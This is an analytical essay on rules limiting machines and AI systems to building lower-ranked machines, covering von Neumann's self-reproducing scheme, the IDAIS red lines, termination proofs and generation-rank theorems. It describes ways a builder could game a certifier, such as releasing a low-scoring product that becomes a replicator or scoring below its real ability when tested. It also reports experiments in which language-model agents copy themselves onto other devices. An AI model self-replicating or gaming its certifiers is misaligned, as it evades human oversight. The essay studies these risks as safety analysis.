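# Gaming a rule that machines may build only lower-level machines

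## The rule that machines may build only lower-level machines

A self-replicating machine can make a working copy of itself. The idea both attracts and worries engineers because the copies can make copies too. In a 1972 lecture, the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined a single "egg machine" whose offspring would grow into an industry able to build cities and launch spaceships. He thought such a technology would solve humanity's purely economic problems if used wisely, but would quickly lead to ecological disaster if used unwisely. The nanotechnology researchers Freitas and Merkle (2004) open the discussion of public safety in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, their long survey of the field, with a quotation from the lecture. They trace the fear of runaway machines back to writers of the 1910s.

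One of the simplest rules to state for controlling such machines is that they may build only machines that rank below them on some scale, such as complexity or ability. If every generation ranks below the one before, the line should eventually end. The rule seems to have no single inventor. Versions of it turn up in a post on a technology site, in Freitas and Merkle's survey and in a statement by some of the best-known AI scientists, and they differ more than they first appear to.

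### Builders, products and scores

A *builder* is a machine or AI system that designs or makes other machines, called its *products*. A product can also be a builder. A *lineage* consists of a builder, its products, their products and so on. A *replicator* is a machine that can make a working copy of itself from materials it can obtain.

Freitas and Merkle observe that essentially all the industrial machinery of their day could make only things other than itself, while a virus can make only more viruses. They expect the factories of the future to do both, with self-copying a very small part of what each factory can do. This is why many people think a flat ban on replicators would sacrifice a lot, and why a rule that only restricts what a machine may build has some appeal.

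The words "from materials it can obtain" make replication depend on a machine's surroundings as well as its design. For an AI system, the materials are a computer to run on and its own files, both of which are easy to obtain. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, count a system as self-replicating if it creates, on a device it can reach, a separate, running copy with the same functions as the original. They tested 32 systems, each made up of a language model and a program that let the model type commands, and gave each system ten attempts. To succeed, a system had to get into the target device, move its own files there, install the model and start the copy as a working service. Eleven of the 32 succeeded. The success rate rose from 10% to 70% as the models grew from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters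 (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

In the main test, the researchers told the systems to replicate and ran everything inside containers on their own server. They chose mainly models whose files anyone can download, because a system that only calls a company's model over the internet cannot copy that model. So the result shows that copying an existing AI system is not hard for a system that has access to its own files. Designing a new machine is a different and larger task, and the rule has to cover both.

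*Metric M* is the measure that assigns each machine a number as its level. It might be the number of parts, the length of the design, or the score on a set of tests. The *certifier* scores a product on M and decides whether it may be released. The certifier could be a government agency, a company's own testing team, or possibly another machine.

### How a machine can copy itself

It is not obvious that a machine can copy itself at all. To build a copy it needs a plan of itself, and if the plan is part of the machine, then the plan must include a plan of the plan, and so on without end. The mathematician John von Neumann, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture of September 1948, showed how to avoid the regress. His machine sits in a reservoir where elementary parts float about in large numbers; about a dozen kinds of part are enough. It has three working components:

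- A constructor, A, reads an instruction tape (a stored description) and assembles whatever machine the tape describes.
- A copier, B, duplicates any tape, whatever is on it.
- A controller, C, switches A and B on in turn and handles the results.

Call the three together D, so that D = A + B + C. D has a slot for a tape and does nothing useful while the slot is empty. Now write a tape that describes D, call it I<sub>D</sub>, and put it in the slot. The whole, D + I<sub>D</sub>, is a machine that von Neumann called E. One pass of E goes like this:

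1. C switches on A. A reads I<sub>D</sub> and assembles a second D from the floating parts. The new D has an empty slot.
2. C switches on B. B goes over the same tape again, this time without acting on it, and produces a second I<sub>D</sub>.
3. C puts the second tape into the new D and cuts the new machine loose.

The reservoir now contains two machines of type E, and each can begin again. (Freitas and Merkle, retelling the scheme, have the copying come before the building. The order makes no difference provided that reading the tape does not destroy it.)

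There is no regress, because the tape describes D but not itself. B makes the new machine's tape by copying the existing one, which it can do without a description of the tape. Von Neumann pointed out that the order of events is not circular either, because D is complete before anyone writes I<sub>D</sub>, and adding the tape does not change D.

Because A will build any machine that the parts allow, given a description, this kind of machine goes by the name of *universal constructor*. Von Neumann drew some further consequences. If the tape describes D together with some other machine F, each pass yields a copy of the replicator and an F besides, so a replicator can also be a useful factory. If a random change then turns the F part of the tape into F′, the machine still copies itself, and its descendants make F′ from then on. A small constructor can also build something larger and more complex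 than itself, since the extra complexity comes in on a longer tape. (He did suspect that below some minimum level machines can build only simpler ones.)

The scheme was worked out only on paper, and it relies heavily on a reservoir of ready-made parts. Outside the reservoir, a replicator would have to find or make its parts. Still, the scheme settles the question of principle. It also shows that what a machine can build depends on its tape as much as on its body, which the rule must account for.

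### The rule, and three versions of it

Put exactly, the *lower-level rule* is that for every builder *b*, and every product *p* that *b* makes,

M(*p*) < M(*b*).

The inequality has to be strict. E builds a machine identical to itself, and any sensible M gives identical machines identical scores, so E breaks the rule whichever M the certifier picks. With "no more than" in place of "less than", E could copy itself forever without breaking the rule. The words "every builder" matter just as much. If the rule bound only the machine that people built first, that machine could build one with a slightly lower score, which could then build anything.

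Morosoph, a user of the technology site Slashdot, gives the plainest version of the rule in *An Implication of the Zeroth Law of Robotics*. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's "zeroth law" forbids a robot to harm humanity or to let humanity come to harm through inaction. Morosoph expects people to build war robots anyway, and such robots cannot follow Asimov's other laws. Morosoph therefore argues that a robot that does not follow the laws should not be able to reproduce, and that if it has to build other robots, they must have "a lower complexity than itself, and carry the same condition". Morosoph also argues that people should destroy any robot that can build robots and does not carry the rule.

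Morosoph's reason is evolutionary. When robots build robots, copying errors will inevitably occur, and errors that favour a robot's own survival will spread. Over many generations the robots would become selfish. Their built-in laws could mutate away, or could stay intact while the rest of the machine came to be "wired around" them. Robots that cannot reproduce would not evolve in this way. This is a fair reason to stop lawless robots from reproducing, but it does not explain why the limit should be on complexity, and Morosoph does not explain how to measure complexity. Presumably the limit is meant to let a war robot make tools but not reproduce. As worded, it applies only to robots that do not follow Asimov's laws. Robots that do follow them may reproduce, and Morosoph expects selection to strengthen the laws in them.

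Freitas and Merkle see no need to release self-replicating systems into the world, because a replicating factory in a controlled environment can make "simpler and more rugged" products for users. Their main example is a medical device that works inside the human body. They say it should not replicate there, since a factory can make it, a doctor can inject it, and someone can remove it when it has done its job. They add that this safer device will also be smaller and more efficient than one that has to do the same job and copy itself. They doubt that the US Food and Drug Administration would ever approve, for general use, a non-biological device that could replicate in a patient.

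Here the level drops only once, when a product leaves the factory. Freitas and Merkle allow the factory to build its equal inside. They rule out replication in the open but don't require products to be simple. Simplicity is mostly a benefit designers get from leaving out the copying machinery. To contain the factory's own replication, they rely on other safeguards, including those in the Foresight Guidelines, a voluntary code for nanotechnology that they helped draft.

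The version of the rule with the most prominent backing concerns AI. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, held its second session in Beijing. The participants included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all Turing Award winners. According to the organisers' account, FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the participants presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials the next day and met with enthusiasm. The text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do. The first is to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". IDAIS specifies that this includes both making exact copies and "creating new AI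 systems of similar or greater abilities".

Under this red line, an AI system may therefore build clearly weaker systems on its own. This is the lower-level rule with ability as the metric, though the wording changes it in several ways. A product that scores slightly below its builder is surely similar to it, so "similar" requires a larger margin, which IDAIS does not specify. The red line also covers a system that improves itself, which the strict inequality misses because a machine that upgrades itself has made no product to score. It applies to what a system is *able* to do, so a system that could copy itself but never has would already violate it. People can lift the ban by approving the work and helping with it.

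IDAIS also covers who does the checking in more detail than the other two. It calls for governments to register large models and puts the burden on developers to show, by tests or mathematical proof, that their systems will not cross the red lines. A separate red line forbids systems that consistently mislead designers or regulators about their ability to cross any of the others, so the scientists evidently foresaw that a machine might deceive the people certifying it.

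The Beijing statement is not binding. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports five dialogues so far, and the latest declaration focuses on cyberattacks and biological misuse. A separate appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, urges governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026.

The three versions would treat von Neumann's E differently. Morosoph would forbid E to copy itself if it were a war robot and allow it if it obeyed Asimov's laws. Freitas and Merkle would allow the copying only inside a sealed factory. IDAIS, if E were an AI system, would forbid it anywhere until people had agreed to it and helped. The hope that the line of machines will end depends on a limit that falls with every generation. Morosoph's version has such a limit, because the robots that a robot builds must carry the same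 condition. So does the Beijing red line, unless people approve an exception, because it binds every AI system, including those made by other AI systems. In Freitas and Merkle's proposal, the limit falls only once, at the factory gate.

### A number to satisfy

So far the builder has been a machine that follows its tape. Suppose instead that it is a capable designer, able to search a great many possible products for one that serves its purpose. It will treat the rule as one more specification, like a weight limit on an aircraft part, and look for the best design that scores below the limit. That design could still be dangerous, because M is calculated for a single product, whereas the danger lies in what the product goes on to do with the parts, instructions and other machines around it.

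Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac" makes a related point. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint, each automatic factory keeps to its allotted area, but the network of factories has no limit and uses up the planet's minerals.

Von Neumann's machine provides an example that doesn't rely on fiction. If M is the number of parts and E's controller is altered to skip the second step, E releases each new D with its slot empty. D cannot build anything in that state, and it has fewer parts than E by exactly the length of the tape, so the rule allows E to build it. But anyone who inserts a copy of I<sub>D</sub> into the slot has a full replicator with the same score as E, which the rule forbids from copying itself.

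This is *gaming*, which means meeting the stated test while defeating its purpose. It does not require intent to deceive. A designer with orders to keep the part count down might leave out the tape. It might even do so for safety, since one safeguard Freitas and Merkle recommend is making machines that cannot replicate without instructions broadcast from outside. Who holds the tapes determines whether the empty slot is a safeguard or a loophole, but D's score is the same either way.

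## The argument that falling levels stop proliferation

The *descent argument* for the lower-level rule is that levels which fall at every generation must run out, after which the last machines can build nothing and replication stops. Morosoph seems to rely on this argument but never spells it out. The post has three omissions that matter: it gives no measure of complexity, no minimum drop in level from builder to product, and no limit on how many robots a robot may build.

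### Seven premises

The conclusion people want is that machines which build machines will not get out of hand. Getting there from the rule takes at least seven premises:

1. Every product scores lower than its builder by at least some fixed step, and no score can go below a certain floor.
2. A machine with a low score on M poses little danger. Freitas and Merkle give some reason to doubt this. They call replication "a rather simple activity when compared to intelligence", and they note that computer viruses and worms are typically only a few kilobytes long. (See "Measures of level, and dangerous replicators that score low on them" and "How choosing designs by a metric separates score from danger".)
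3. The certifier can score each machine alone, because a group of low-scoring machines is no more dangerous than its members. (See "Dividing a forbidden capability among several permitted machines".)
4. A product's score stays true after its release. (See "Machines that gain capability after certification".)
5. The test shows what the product can really do. (See "Products that score below their real ability when tested".)
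6. The certifier can check any design that a builder submits. (See "Whether a certifier can work out what a design will eventually build".)
7. The rule binds every product, and every product's products. (See "Whether later generations inherit the restriction".)

The mathematics concerns only the falling scores. A machine with the lowest possible score is not allowed to build anything, because nothing can score lower, so a lineage that obeys the rule must end there if it has not ended already. Whether that machine is also *unable* to build anything depends on whether its score is accurate.

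### Why whole numbers run out

Suppose M gives every machine a whole number, zero or higher. A machine that scores 20 may build only machines that score 19 or lower, those may build only machines that score 18 or lower, and after at most 20 steps the lineage reaches a machine that may build nothing.

The argument works because "less than" is *well-founded* on the whole numbers. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, give the standard definition that every non-empty subset has a minimal element, a member with no other member below it. If an endless lineage existed, the set of its machines' scores would therefore have a smallest member. But the machine with that score would have built another machine with a lower score, which is a contradiction. An endless lineage is therefore impossible, a result usually expressed by saying that there is no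 infinite descending chain.

Computer scientists use the same argument to prove that a program will stop. They look for a *ranking function*, which assigns each state of the program a number that falls on each pass through a loop. *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (2025) traces the method to Turing in 1948 and credits Floyd with popularising it in 1967. If each pass through the loop is a generation, M serves as the ranking function.

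But the programmer, unlike the certifier, can pick a function that suits the loop. Li and colleagues describe a loop with two numbers, *x* and *y*. Each pass subtracts *y* from *x* and then adds 1 to *y*, and the loop stops when *x* is no longer positive. If *x* starts at 5 and *y* at −2, the values of *x* are 5, 7, 8, 8, 7, 5, 2 and −2. The loop always ends, but *x* can rise at first, and no score of the form *ax* + *by* + *c* both falls on every pass and has a floor. The score −*y* falls on every pass, but it has no floor because it falls further when *x* starts larger. A two-stage function works if it uses −*y* until *y* is positive and *x* from then on. A certifier can't tailor M like this, because M has to be fixed before anyone knows what the builders will design. The rule will therefore forbid some lineages that would have died out anyway.

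A proof of termination also covers only the program that somebody checked. Li and colleagues ask a language model to propose ranking functions, and they check, among other things, that the model has not altered the program. They call such a change potential cheating, since the proof might then hold only for the altered version. A certifier has much the same problem with a product that changes after its release.

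### Falling forever without getting low

Many natural measures of level are not whole numbers. Speed and probability of success, for example, can take any value in a range, and "less than" is not well-founded on the fractions or the real numbers. Suppose the *n*th machine in a lineage scores

M<sub>*n*</sub> = 50 + 50/*n*.

The first machine scores 100, the second 75, the third about 66.7, the tenth 55 and the hundredth 50.5. Each scores lower than its builder, as the rule requires, yet the lineage never ends and no machine in it reaches 50. If machines that score above 50 are dangerous, every machine in the lineage is dangerous, even though nobody has deceived the certifier about any of them.

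The problem is that each drop in score is smaller than the last. The drop from the *n*th machine to the next is 50/(*n*(*n* + 1)), which is 25 for the first machine and about 0.005 for the hundredth. A floor does not help here, since these scores already have one.

Requiring a minimum step fixes this. *Efficient Ranking Function-Based Termination Analysis with Bi-Directional Feedback* (2024) requires a real-valued ranking function to have a lower bound and to fall by some minimum amount on each pass through a loop. If M is the original score, θ the bound and δ the minimum step, then (M − θ)/δ is a new score that falls by at least 1 each time. Rounding it down gives a whole number, as in *The Automatic Synthesis of Linear Ranking Functions* (2010), so the argument of the previous section applies. With a floor of 0 and a minimum step of 5, a machine that scores 100 can have at most 20 generations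 of descendants.

Rounding the scores has a similar effect. If M runs from 0 to 100 and the certifier reports it to two decimal places, only 10,001 scores are possible, and Li and colleagues point out that "less than" is well-founded on any finite set of numbers. So the failure is easy to fix on paper. But a lineage could still run for 10,000 generations, which is hardly a limit. The step also has to be larger than the error in the test, or a product no weaker than its builder could pass as weaker by luck. (How to choose the step belongs to "Defences against gaming the rule".)

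Some scores guarantee that a line of machines will end but set no advance limit on the number of generations. Suppose the certifier gives each machine two whole numbers and compares the second only when the first is a tie, as in a dictionary. This ordering is well-founded too. But a machine that scores (1, 0) may build one that scores (0, 1,000,000), which can have a million generations of descendants, and the builder could have chosen an even larger second number. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, ranks idealised AI systems by ordinal numbers, which also allow this. "Theorems in which a product must rank below its builder" covers that ranking.

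### Lineages that end and are still vast

The argument so far concerns only the length of a single line of descent. The lower-level rule does not limit how many machines each builder can make.

Suppose that the first machine is at level L, that every machine above level 0 builds *b* products, and that each product is exactly one level below its builder. The first machine has *b* products, those have *b*<sup>2</sup> between them, and so on down to level 0. The total is

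1 + *b* + *b*<sup>2</sup> + … + *b*<sup>L</sup> = (*b*<sup>L+1</sup> − 1)/(*b* − 1).

For L = 20, this comes to 2,097,151 machines if *b* = 2 and about 1.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> if *b* = 10. Every machine obeys the rule, and building stops after 20 generations.

Most of these machines are at the lowest levels, with about half at level 0 when *b* is 2 and about 90% when *b* is 10. If a low score means little danger, most are individually harmless. But if machines become dangerous at level 10, the larger lineage still contains about 11 billion dangerous ones. The rule also sets no limit on *b*, so a builder at level 1 could keep making level-0 machines for as long as it had materials.

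Programs that let AI agents start other agents already limit the number of layers and the number of agents separately. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the manual for its programming tool Claude Code, gives a default limit of three layers of agents below the main conversation. Agents at the limit generally don't get the tool for starting more. A separate setting blocks new agents while 20 are running, with some exceptions, but there is no limit on the total over a session. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the guide for its Codex tool, gives defaults of one layer and six agents open at a time. It warns that deeper nesting can lead to "repeated fan-out", with higher costs and delays. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, from the manual of an open-source agent program, gives a default of five layers and at most five active children per agent. If no other limit applied, that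 would allow 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,906 agents at once, counting the first.

In these programs, the number of further layers an agent may start falls with each layer. The agents' ability need not fall, since by default a nested agent that a Claude Code user defines runs on the same model as the agent that started it. The nesting still ends, because the descent argument works for any counter that goes down and has a minimum. We therefore can't infer how capable the members of a lineage are from the fact that the lineage will end.

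The file-sharing network Gnutella shows how far something can spread under a falling counter. Each message carried a number that limited how many times users' computers could pass it on, so every message eventually stopped spreading. *gnutella cant scale* gives a formula for the greatest number of users a message could reach. In eight hops, a message could reach at most 13,120 users if each had four connections, the default in the original program, or 7,686,400 if each had eight.

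The numbers are even larger for living cells. According to *Management of multicellular senescence and oxidative stress*, human foetal cells grown in culture double 40 to 60 times before they can no longer divide, while mouse cells double about 15 times. If every cell survived and kept dividing, one cell would become 32,768 after 15 doublings and about 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> after 50.

### Copies, endings and quantities

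Three claims are easily confused here: that no machine makes an exact copy of itself, that no lineage goes on forever, and that there will never be a dangerous number of machines. The third matters most to anyone living near the machines.

The strict inequality is enough to ban exact copies, as it did with von Neumann's E, even when M takes fractional values. It also prevents any descendant from being a copy of an ancestor, since scores that only fall can never return to an earlier value. But the lineage that scores 50 + 50/*n* contains no copies and never ends. To rule out endless lineages, the certifier also needs the floor and the minimum step. The lineage of 1.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> machines has both, so ruling out a dangerous number of machines also takes a limit on numbers, whether from a quota or from a shortage of materials.

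A lineage of machines can be contained without ever ending. A machine that builds one exact copy of itself and then shuts down for good breaks the lower-level rule, and its lineage could last forever, but no more than two of the machines would ever be running at once.

Biologists who work on gene drives have had to distinguish between ending and containment. A gene drive is a genetic element that offspring inherit more often than normal inheritance would allow, so it can spread through a wild population. Since people might not want it to spread everywhere, some researchers have proposed a "daisy-chain" version, split into separate parts, that uses itself up. *Conservation demands safe gene drive* describes a chain in which D drives C, C drives B and B drives A. Nothing drives D, so it dwindles. C then has nothing to drive it and dwindles too, and so on until the whole drive stops. This is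 the descent argument applied to genes. *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* presents mathematical models which suggest that such a drive will not spread indefinitely through successive populations.

Even so, *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines*, which assesses the European Food Safety Authority's guidance on genetically modified insects, classes daisy-chain drives as self-limiting but "non-localised". Because the drive is temporary, the paper predicts "some degree of spatial restriction", which is much weaker than a guarantee that the drive will stay where it is released.

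If the score is a whole number and the machines obey the rule, the descent argument gives the certifier the maximum length of every lineage before the first machine starts work. This partly answers Morosoph's worry that copying errors would make robots selfish, because twenty generations leave little time for slow change. However, 10<sup>20</sup> machines would still provide a great many errors for selection to act on.

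The certifier can also sharply limit the number of machines by choosing a low starting level. With L = 2, ten products per machine make only 111 machines in all. With L = 1, the first machine is a factory whose products build nothing.

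## Theorems in which a product must rank below its builder

The descent argument works only if somebody makes the levels fall. If there were a measure on which no machine could build its equal, the levels would fall without enforcement, and a builder would have nothing to game. Von Neumann considered this possibility in 1948 and concluded that it holds, at most, for fairly simple machines. Later researchers have proved versions that hold more widely, but only by choosing the measure carefully and adding conditions that a builder can avoid meeting.

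### Why complication seemed bound to fall

Von Neumann called a machine's level its "complication", and he started from the common expectation that complication drops whenever one machine builds another. If machine A can build machine B, then A must somehow contain a complete description of B, as well as the equipment to read the description and carry it out. So A seems to contain everything in B and something extra.

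He granted that this sounds plausible but pointed out that living things contradict it. Organisms have offspring as complex as themselves, and complexity has even increased over long periods of evolution.

In the tape scheme, E builds a second D, which is less than E, and then adds a copy of the tape, which makes up exactly the difference. The expectation that a product must rank below its builder leaves out copying, which works on an object of any complexity.

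If a constructor builds a second constructor without copying the description, the expected decline occurs. In *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, Doubrovinski (2026) does not count such construction as self-reproduction.

When a constructor builds something larger than itself, the tape supplies the extra complexity. Whether complexity falls from builder to product therefore depends on whether the tape counts as part of the builder. If it does, the builder outranks any product that it builds from the tape and releases without one, but if it doesn't, a small constructor can build a product that far outranks it.

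Part of the old expectation still holds. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a machine is the length of the shortest program that outputs its description. Suppose that a fixed computable procedure turns a builder and its tape into a single product. Running this procedure on the output of the shortest program for the builder and tape gives the product, so the product's complexity can exceed theirs by at most a constant, which depends on the procedure and not on the machines. Doubrovinski lists this among the standard facts of the subject. Complexity therefore can't rise much without outside information, but it doesn't have to fall.

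### "Necessary degeneracy" and von Neumann's threshold

Some people have held that complexity must always fall from builder to product. *Theoretical Background*, by the Replicating Systems Concepts Team of a NASA study, calls this claim "necessary degeneracy" and gives the usual example of an automated assembly line, which can make a car, although no number of cars will ever make an assembly line.

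This is true of cars, which don't build anything. It shows that one kind of product ranks below its builder, but the claim is about every product of every builder. The team replies that a machine can follow instructions without knowing what they will produce. A cell infected by a virus, for example, follows the virus's DNA and makes virus particles until it bursts.

The team also points out that a constructor might build many "sterile" machines and then, just once, copy itself, including the instructions for making more. From then on the process can become "explosive", even if most products rank well below their builders.

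Von Neumann kept a limited form of necessary degeneracy. He thought that machines at low levels of complication can probably build only less complicated ones. At a certain minimum level, machines that can copy themselves or build something more complicated become possible. Machines above that level can still build simpler things, and most of what they build may well be simpler.

He offered this interpretation at the end of his lecture but did not prove it. Menezes and Kabamba (2008), in *On the Seeding of Self-Reproducing Systems*, note that he defined neither complexity nor degeneracy and never computed the threshold. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) says that he described the threshold loosely as a "minimum number of parts" or a "critical size", and suggests using the minimum description length of a self-reproducing machine instead.

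A threshold measured in parts would depend on what counts as a part. Von Neumann remarked that a single kind of elementary part could be enough if it did enough. The NASA team's extreme example is a row of industrial robots, each complete except for one fuse. A working robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which makes two working robots. In this environment, a machine that can insert a fuse is above the threshold for replication. On the bare Moon, a replicator would have to start from soil, and the team expects its instructions to be vastly longer. The level below which machines can't replicate therefore depends on their environment.

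### Generation rank

The University of Michigan engineers Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011), in *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*, turned the idea into a theorem by measuring something more definite. Their *generation rank* reflects how many successive generations of machines an entity can give rise to. Menezes and Kabamba set out the definitions. A *generation system* has four parts:

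- a set U, which contains the machines, the resources and whatever comes out of attempts at building;
- a set S of machines, which is part of U;
- a set R of resources that machines can use, which is also part of U;
- a function G, where G(*x*, *r*) is what results when machine *x* works on resource *r*.

A machine can be a robot, a bacterium or a piece of software. If G(*x*, *r*) = *y*, then *x* can generate *y*, and if G(*x*, *r*) = *x*, then *x* replicates.

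The next step is to sort the machines by what they can make. S<sub>0</sub> is the set of all the machines. S<sub>1</sub> contains the machines that can make some machine, S<sub>2</sub> contains those that can make a member of S<sub>1</sub>, and in general S<sub>*i*+1</sub> contains those that can make a member of S<sub>*i*</sub>. Each set lies inside the one before it. The rank of the whole system, ρ, is the first *i* for which S<sub>*i*</sub> and S<sub>*i*+1</sub> are the same. A machine that belongs to every set has rank ρ, or *full rank*. Any other machine's rank is the number of the last set that contains it.

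Suppose a workshop has four kinds of machine. An arm can't make machines. A press makes arms, and a line makes presses. A factory makes lines from one resource and more factories from another. The sets are as follows:

| Set | Members |
|---|---|
| S<sub>0</sub> | arm, press, line, factory |
| S<sub>1</sub> | press, line, factory |
| S<sub>2</sub> | line, factory |
| S<sub>3</sub> | factory |
| S<sub>4</sub> | factory |

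The sets stop shrinking at S<sub>3</sub>, so ρ = 3. The arm has rank 0, the press 1, the line 2 and the factory 3.

Kabamba and colleagues prove that in most cases rank strictly and irreversibly falls from parent to descendant. Suppose the line in the example, which has rank 2, could make a machine of rank 2 or higher. That product would belong to S<sub>2</sub>, so the line would belong to S<sub>3</sub> and have rank at least 3, contradicting its rank of 2. The same reasoning applies to every machine below full rank. A machine with full rank belongs to S<sub>ρ</sub>, which is the same set as S<sub>ρ+1</sub>, so it can make at least one other machine with full rank, as the factory does when it makes a factory. The rank at which a machine can avoid decline, which Kabamba and colleagues call the von Neumann rank threshold, is therefore ρ.

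On this measure, most builders can't make their equals, and no one has to enforce that limit. The theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because below full rank the measure counts the generations still to come, and each generation uses one up. The theorem also doesn't apply to the one machine in the workshop that could get out of control.

A machine's rank means little without the system it belongs to. If we remove the resource from which the factory makes factories, S<sub>3</sub> still contains the factory, but S<sub>4</sub> and S<sub>5</sub> are empty, so ρ rises to 4. The factory's rank is still 3, but all its lineages now end. If we instead add to the original workshop a kit from which an arm can assemble a factory, every machine can make some machine, so S<sub>1</sub> equals S<sub>0</sub> and ρ = 0. All four machines then have rank 0, which is full rank. The arm has the same rank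 as before, but its descendants can now go on forever.

If a certifier used generation rank as M, the lower-level rule would forbid exactly one kind of construction, a full-rank machine making another full-rank machine. Every other product ranks lower automatically. In a system with finitely many machines, that would rule out any product able to found an endless lineage, which is what the descent argument is after. However, the certifier would have to know everything that a product could go on to build with any available resource. (See "Whether a certifier can work out what a design will eventually build".)

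The engineers who developed the theory wanted to avoid decline. Menezes and Kabamba are interested in robot colonies on other worlds. Every kilogram of payload sent there requires launching another eighty, so they would rather send a small set of machines that can build the rest and continue building. Kabamba and colleagues also derive the minimum amount of information needed to specify a machine whose descendants don't decline, and the minimum length of its description in a given language. These results precisely define the threshold that von Neumann left vague.

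The theory was tested on a simulated robot arm that assembles another arm from its components. Reproduction counted as successful if the components ended up within an allowed tolerance. Without error correction, small errors grew from one generation to the next until reproduction failed. Reproduction succeeded when the arms could sense and correct their errors. The computed thresholds agreed with the simulations in both cases. Any competent designer would add error correction simply to improve quality, but here it also determined whether the lineage died out.

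The definitions also assume that machines build alone. In *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View*, Gitik (2018) drops this assumption because several robots might have to work together to make a new one. In Gitik's version, a set of machines self-replicates if it produces that same set when given suitable resources. Under the original definition, two machines that can each build nothing alone would both have rank 0, even if together they could build another such pair.

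Gitik also gives a mathematical example of how decline can depend on which machines a system contains. The machines are polynomials, and each one "builds" its derivative. Then *t*<sup>3</sup> builds 3*t*<sup>2</sup>, which builds 6*t*, then 6, then 0. The degree falls at every step until it reaches zero, the only polynomial that builds itself. If the system also includes more general functions, decline is no longer guaranteed, because the exponential *e*<sup>*t*</sup> is its own derivative and so builds exact copies of itself forever.

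### Programs that print programs

Alexander asks whether an artificial general intelligence (AGI) can create a more intelligent one. For a certain theoretical kind of intelligence, it can't without outside help. The AGIs are heavily idealised. They know everything that follows logically from what they know, and Alexander calls an AGI *truthful* if everything it knows is true.

To measure their intelligence, Alexander first needs a simple model of machines that build machines that build machines. "A program that prints programs" is not enough, because the printed programs might not print any programs themselves, and adding another layer only moves the problem along. Alexander therefore takes the smallest set of programs such that a program belongs to the set exactly when all its outputs do. Some members are:

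- P<sub>0</sub>, which stops at once. It has no outputs, so none of them can fail the condition.
- P<sub>1</sub>, which prints P<sub>0</sub> and stops.
- P<sub>2</sub>, which prints P<sub>1</sub> and stops.
- P<sub>ω</sub>, which prints P<sub>0</sub>, then P<sub>1</sub>, then P<sub>2</sub>, and so on forever.

Each program's level is an *ordinal*. The ordinals begin with the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and continue with ω, the smallest ordinal larger than every whole number, then ω + 1 and beyond. A program's level is the smallest ordinal larger than the levels of all its outputs. So P<sub>0</sub> has level 0, P<sub>1</sub> has level 1, P<sub>2</sub> has level 2 and P<sub>ω</sub> has level ω. A program that prints P<sub>ω</sub> and stops has level ω + 1.

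Every output ranks below the program that prints it, so the lower-level rule can't fail within this set, because the definition excludes the programs that would break it. The NASA team mentions that people have written many programs that print copies of themselves. Such a program could belong to the set only if it already belonged, so the smallest set leaves it out.

### Why a lone AGI outranks its product

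An AGI's level is the smallest ordinal larger than the level of every program that it *knows* to be in the set. Suppose that a truthful AGI, X, creates another truthful AGI, Y, and that X knows both Y's code and the fact that Y is truthful. Alexander proves that X has the higher level, as follows:

1. Imagine telling Y to spend eternity listing the highest-level programs in the set that it can think of. Call the list L.
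2. Because X knows Y's code, X can write a program P that prints exactly L. X only has to paste Y's code into a program that simulates an AGI following that command. It never has to run the result.
3. Because X knows that Y is truthful, X knows that everything on L really is in the set. All of P's outputs are therefore in the set, so P is too, and X knows this.
4. X's level is therefore higher than P's. But P's level is the smallest ordinal above everything on L, which is exactly Y's level. So X outranks Y.

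There is no infinite descending chain of ordinals, just as there is none of whole numbers. So a line of truthful AGIs can't go on forever if each one creates the next, knows its code and knows that it is truthful. Alexander compares this with the Knight-Darwin Law in biology, which holds that no line of organisms can continue forever with a single parent in every generation. The earlier paper *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) points out that this conclusion doesn't mention levels, so someone who rejects ordinals as a measure of intelligence still has to accept it.

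The theorem also covers an AGI that modifies itself, if it knows the new version's code and knows that the new version is truthful. It also covers a builder that picks its product at random from a known list. If the builder knows that its product will be truthful, it must know that every machine on the list is truthful, so it outranks all of them.

It does not cover plain copying. An AGI that knows its own code can print a copy of itself, and the copy obviously has the same level. Alexander's answer is that the AGI can't then know that the copy is truthful, because it would thereby know that it is truthful itself. Versions of Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that an idealised truthful AGI can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness. This saves the theorem but isn't much help to a certifier. The decline applies only to builders that know they can trust what they build, and a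 reckless builder can copy itself as often as it likes. (Trust between an agent and its successor belongs to "Whether later generations inherit the restriction".)

### A level that sets no limit

A program at level 20 can start a chain of at most 20 further programs. For any whole number *n*, one of P<sub>ω</sub>'s outputs is P<sub>*n*</sub>, which prints P<sub>*n*−1</sub>, and so on down to P<sub>0</sub>, so *n* more programs follow P<sub>*n*</sub>. Every chain from P<sub>ω</sub> ends, but there is no upper limit on their length.

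Higher ordinals allow this more than once. A program at level ω·2, which is ω followed by a second ω, can print one at level ω + *n*. After *n* more steps the chain can reach P<sub>ω</sub>, which can again print a program at any finite level.

Generation rank can't describe P<sub>ω</sub> properly. If the system consists of P<sub>ω</sub> and all the programs it prints, then P<sub>ω</sub> belongs to all the sets S<sub>0</sub>, S<sub>1</sub>, S<sub>2</sub>, …, just as the self-copying factory did, but every program it prints eventually drops out. The guarantee that a full-rank machine can make another depends on the sets eventually ceasing to shrink. They always do when there are finitely many machines, but they don't here.

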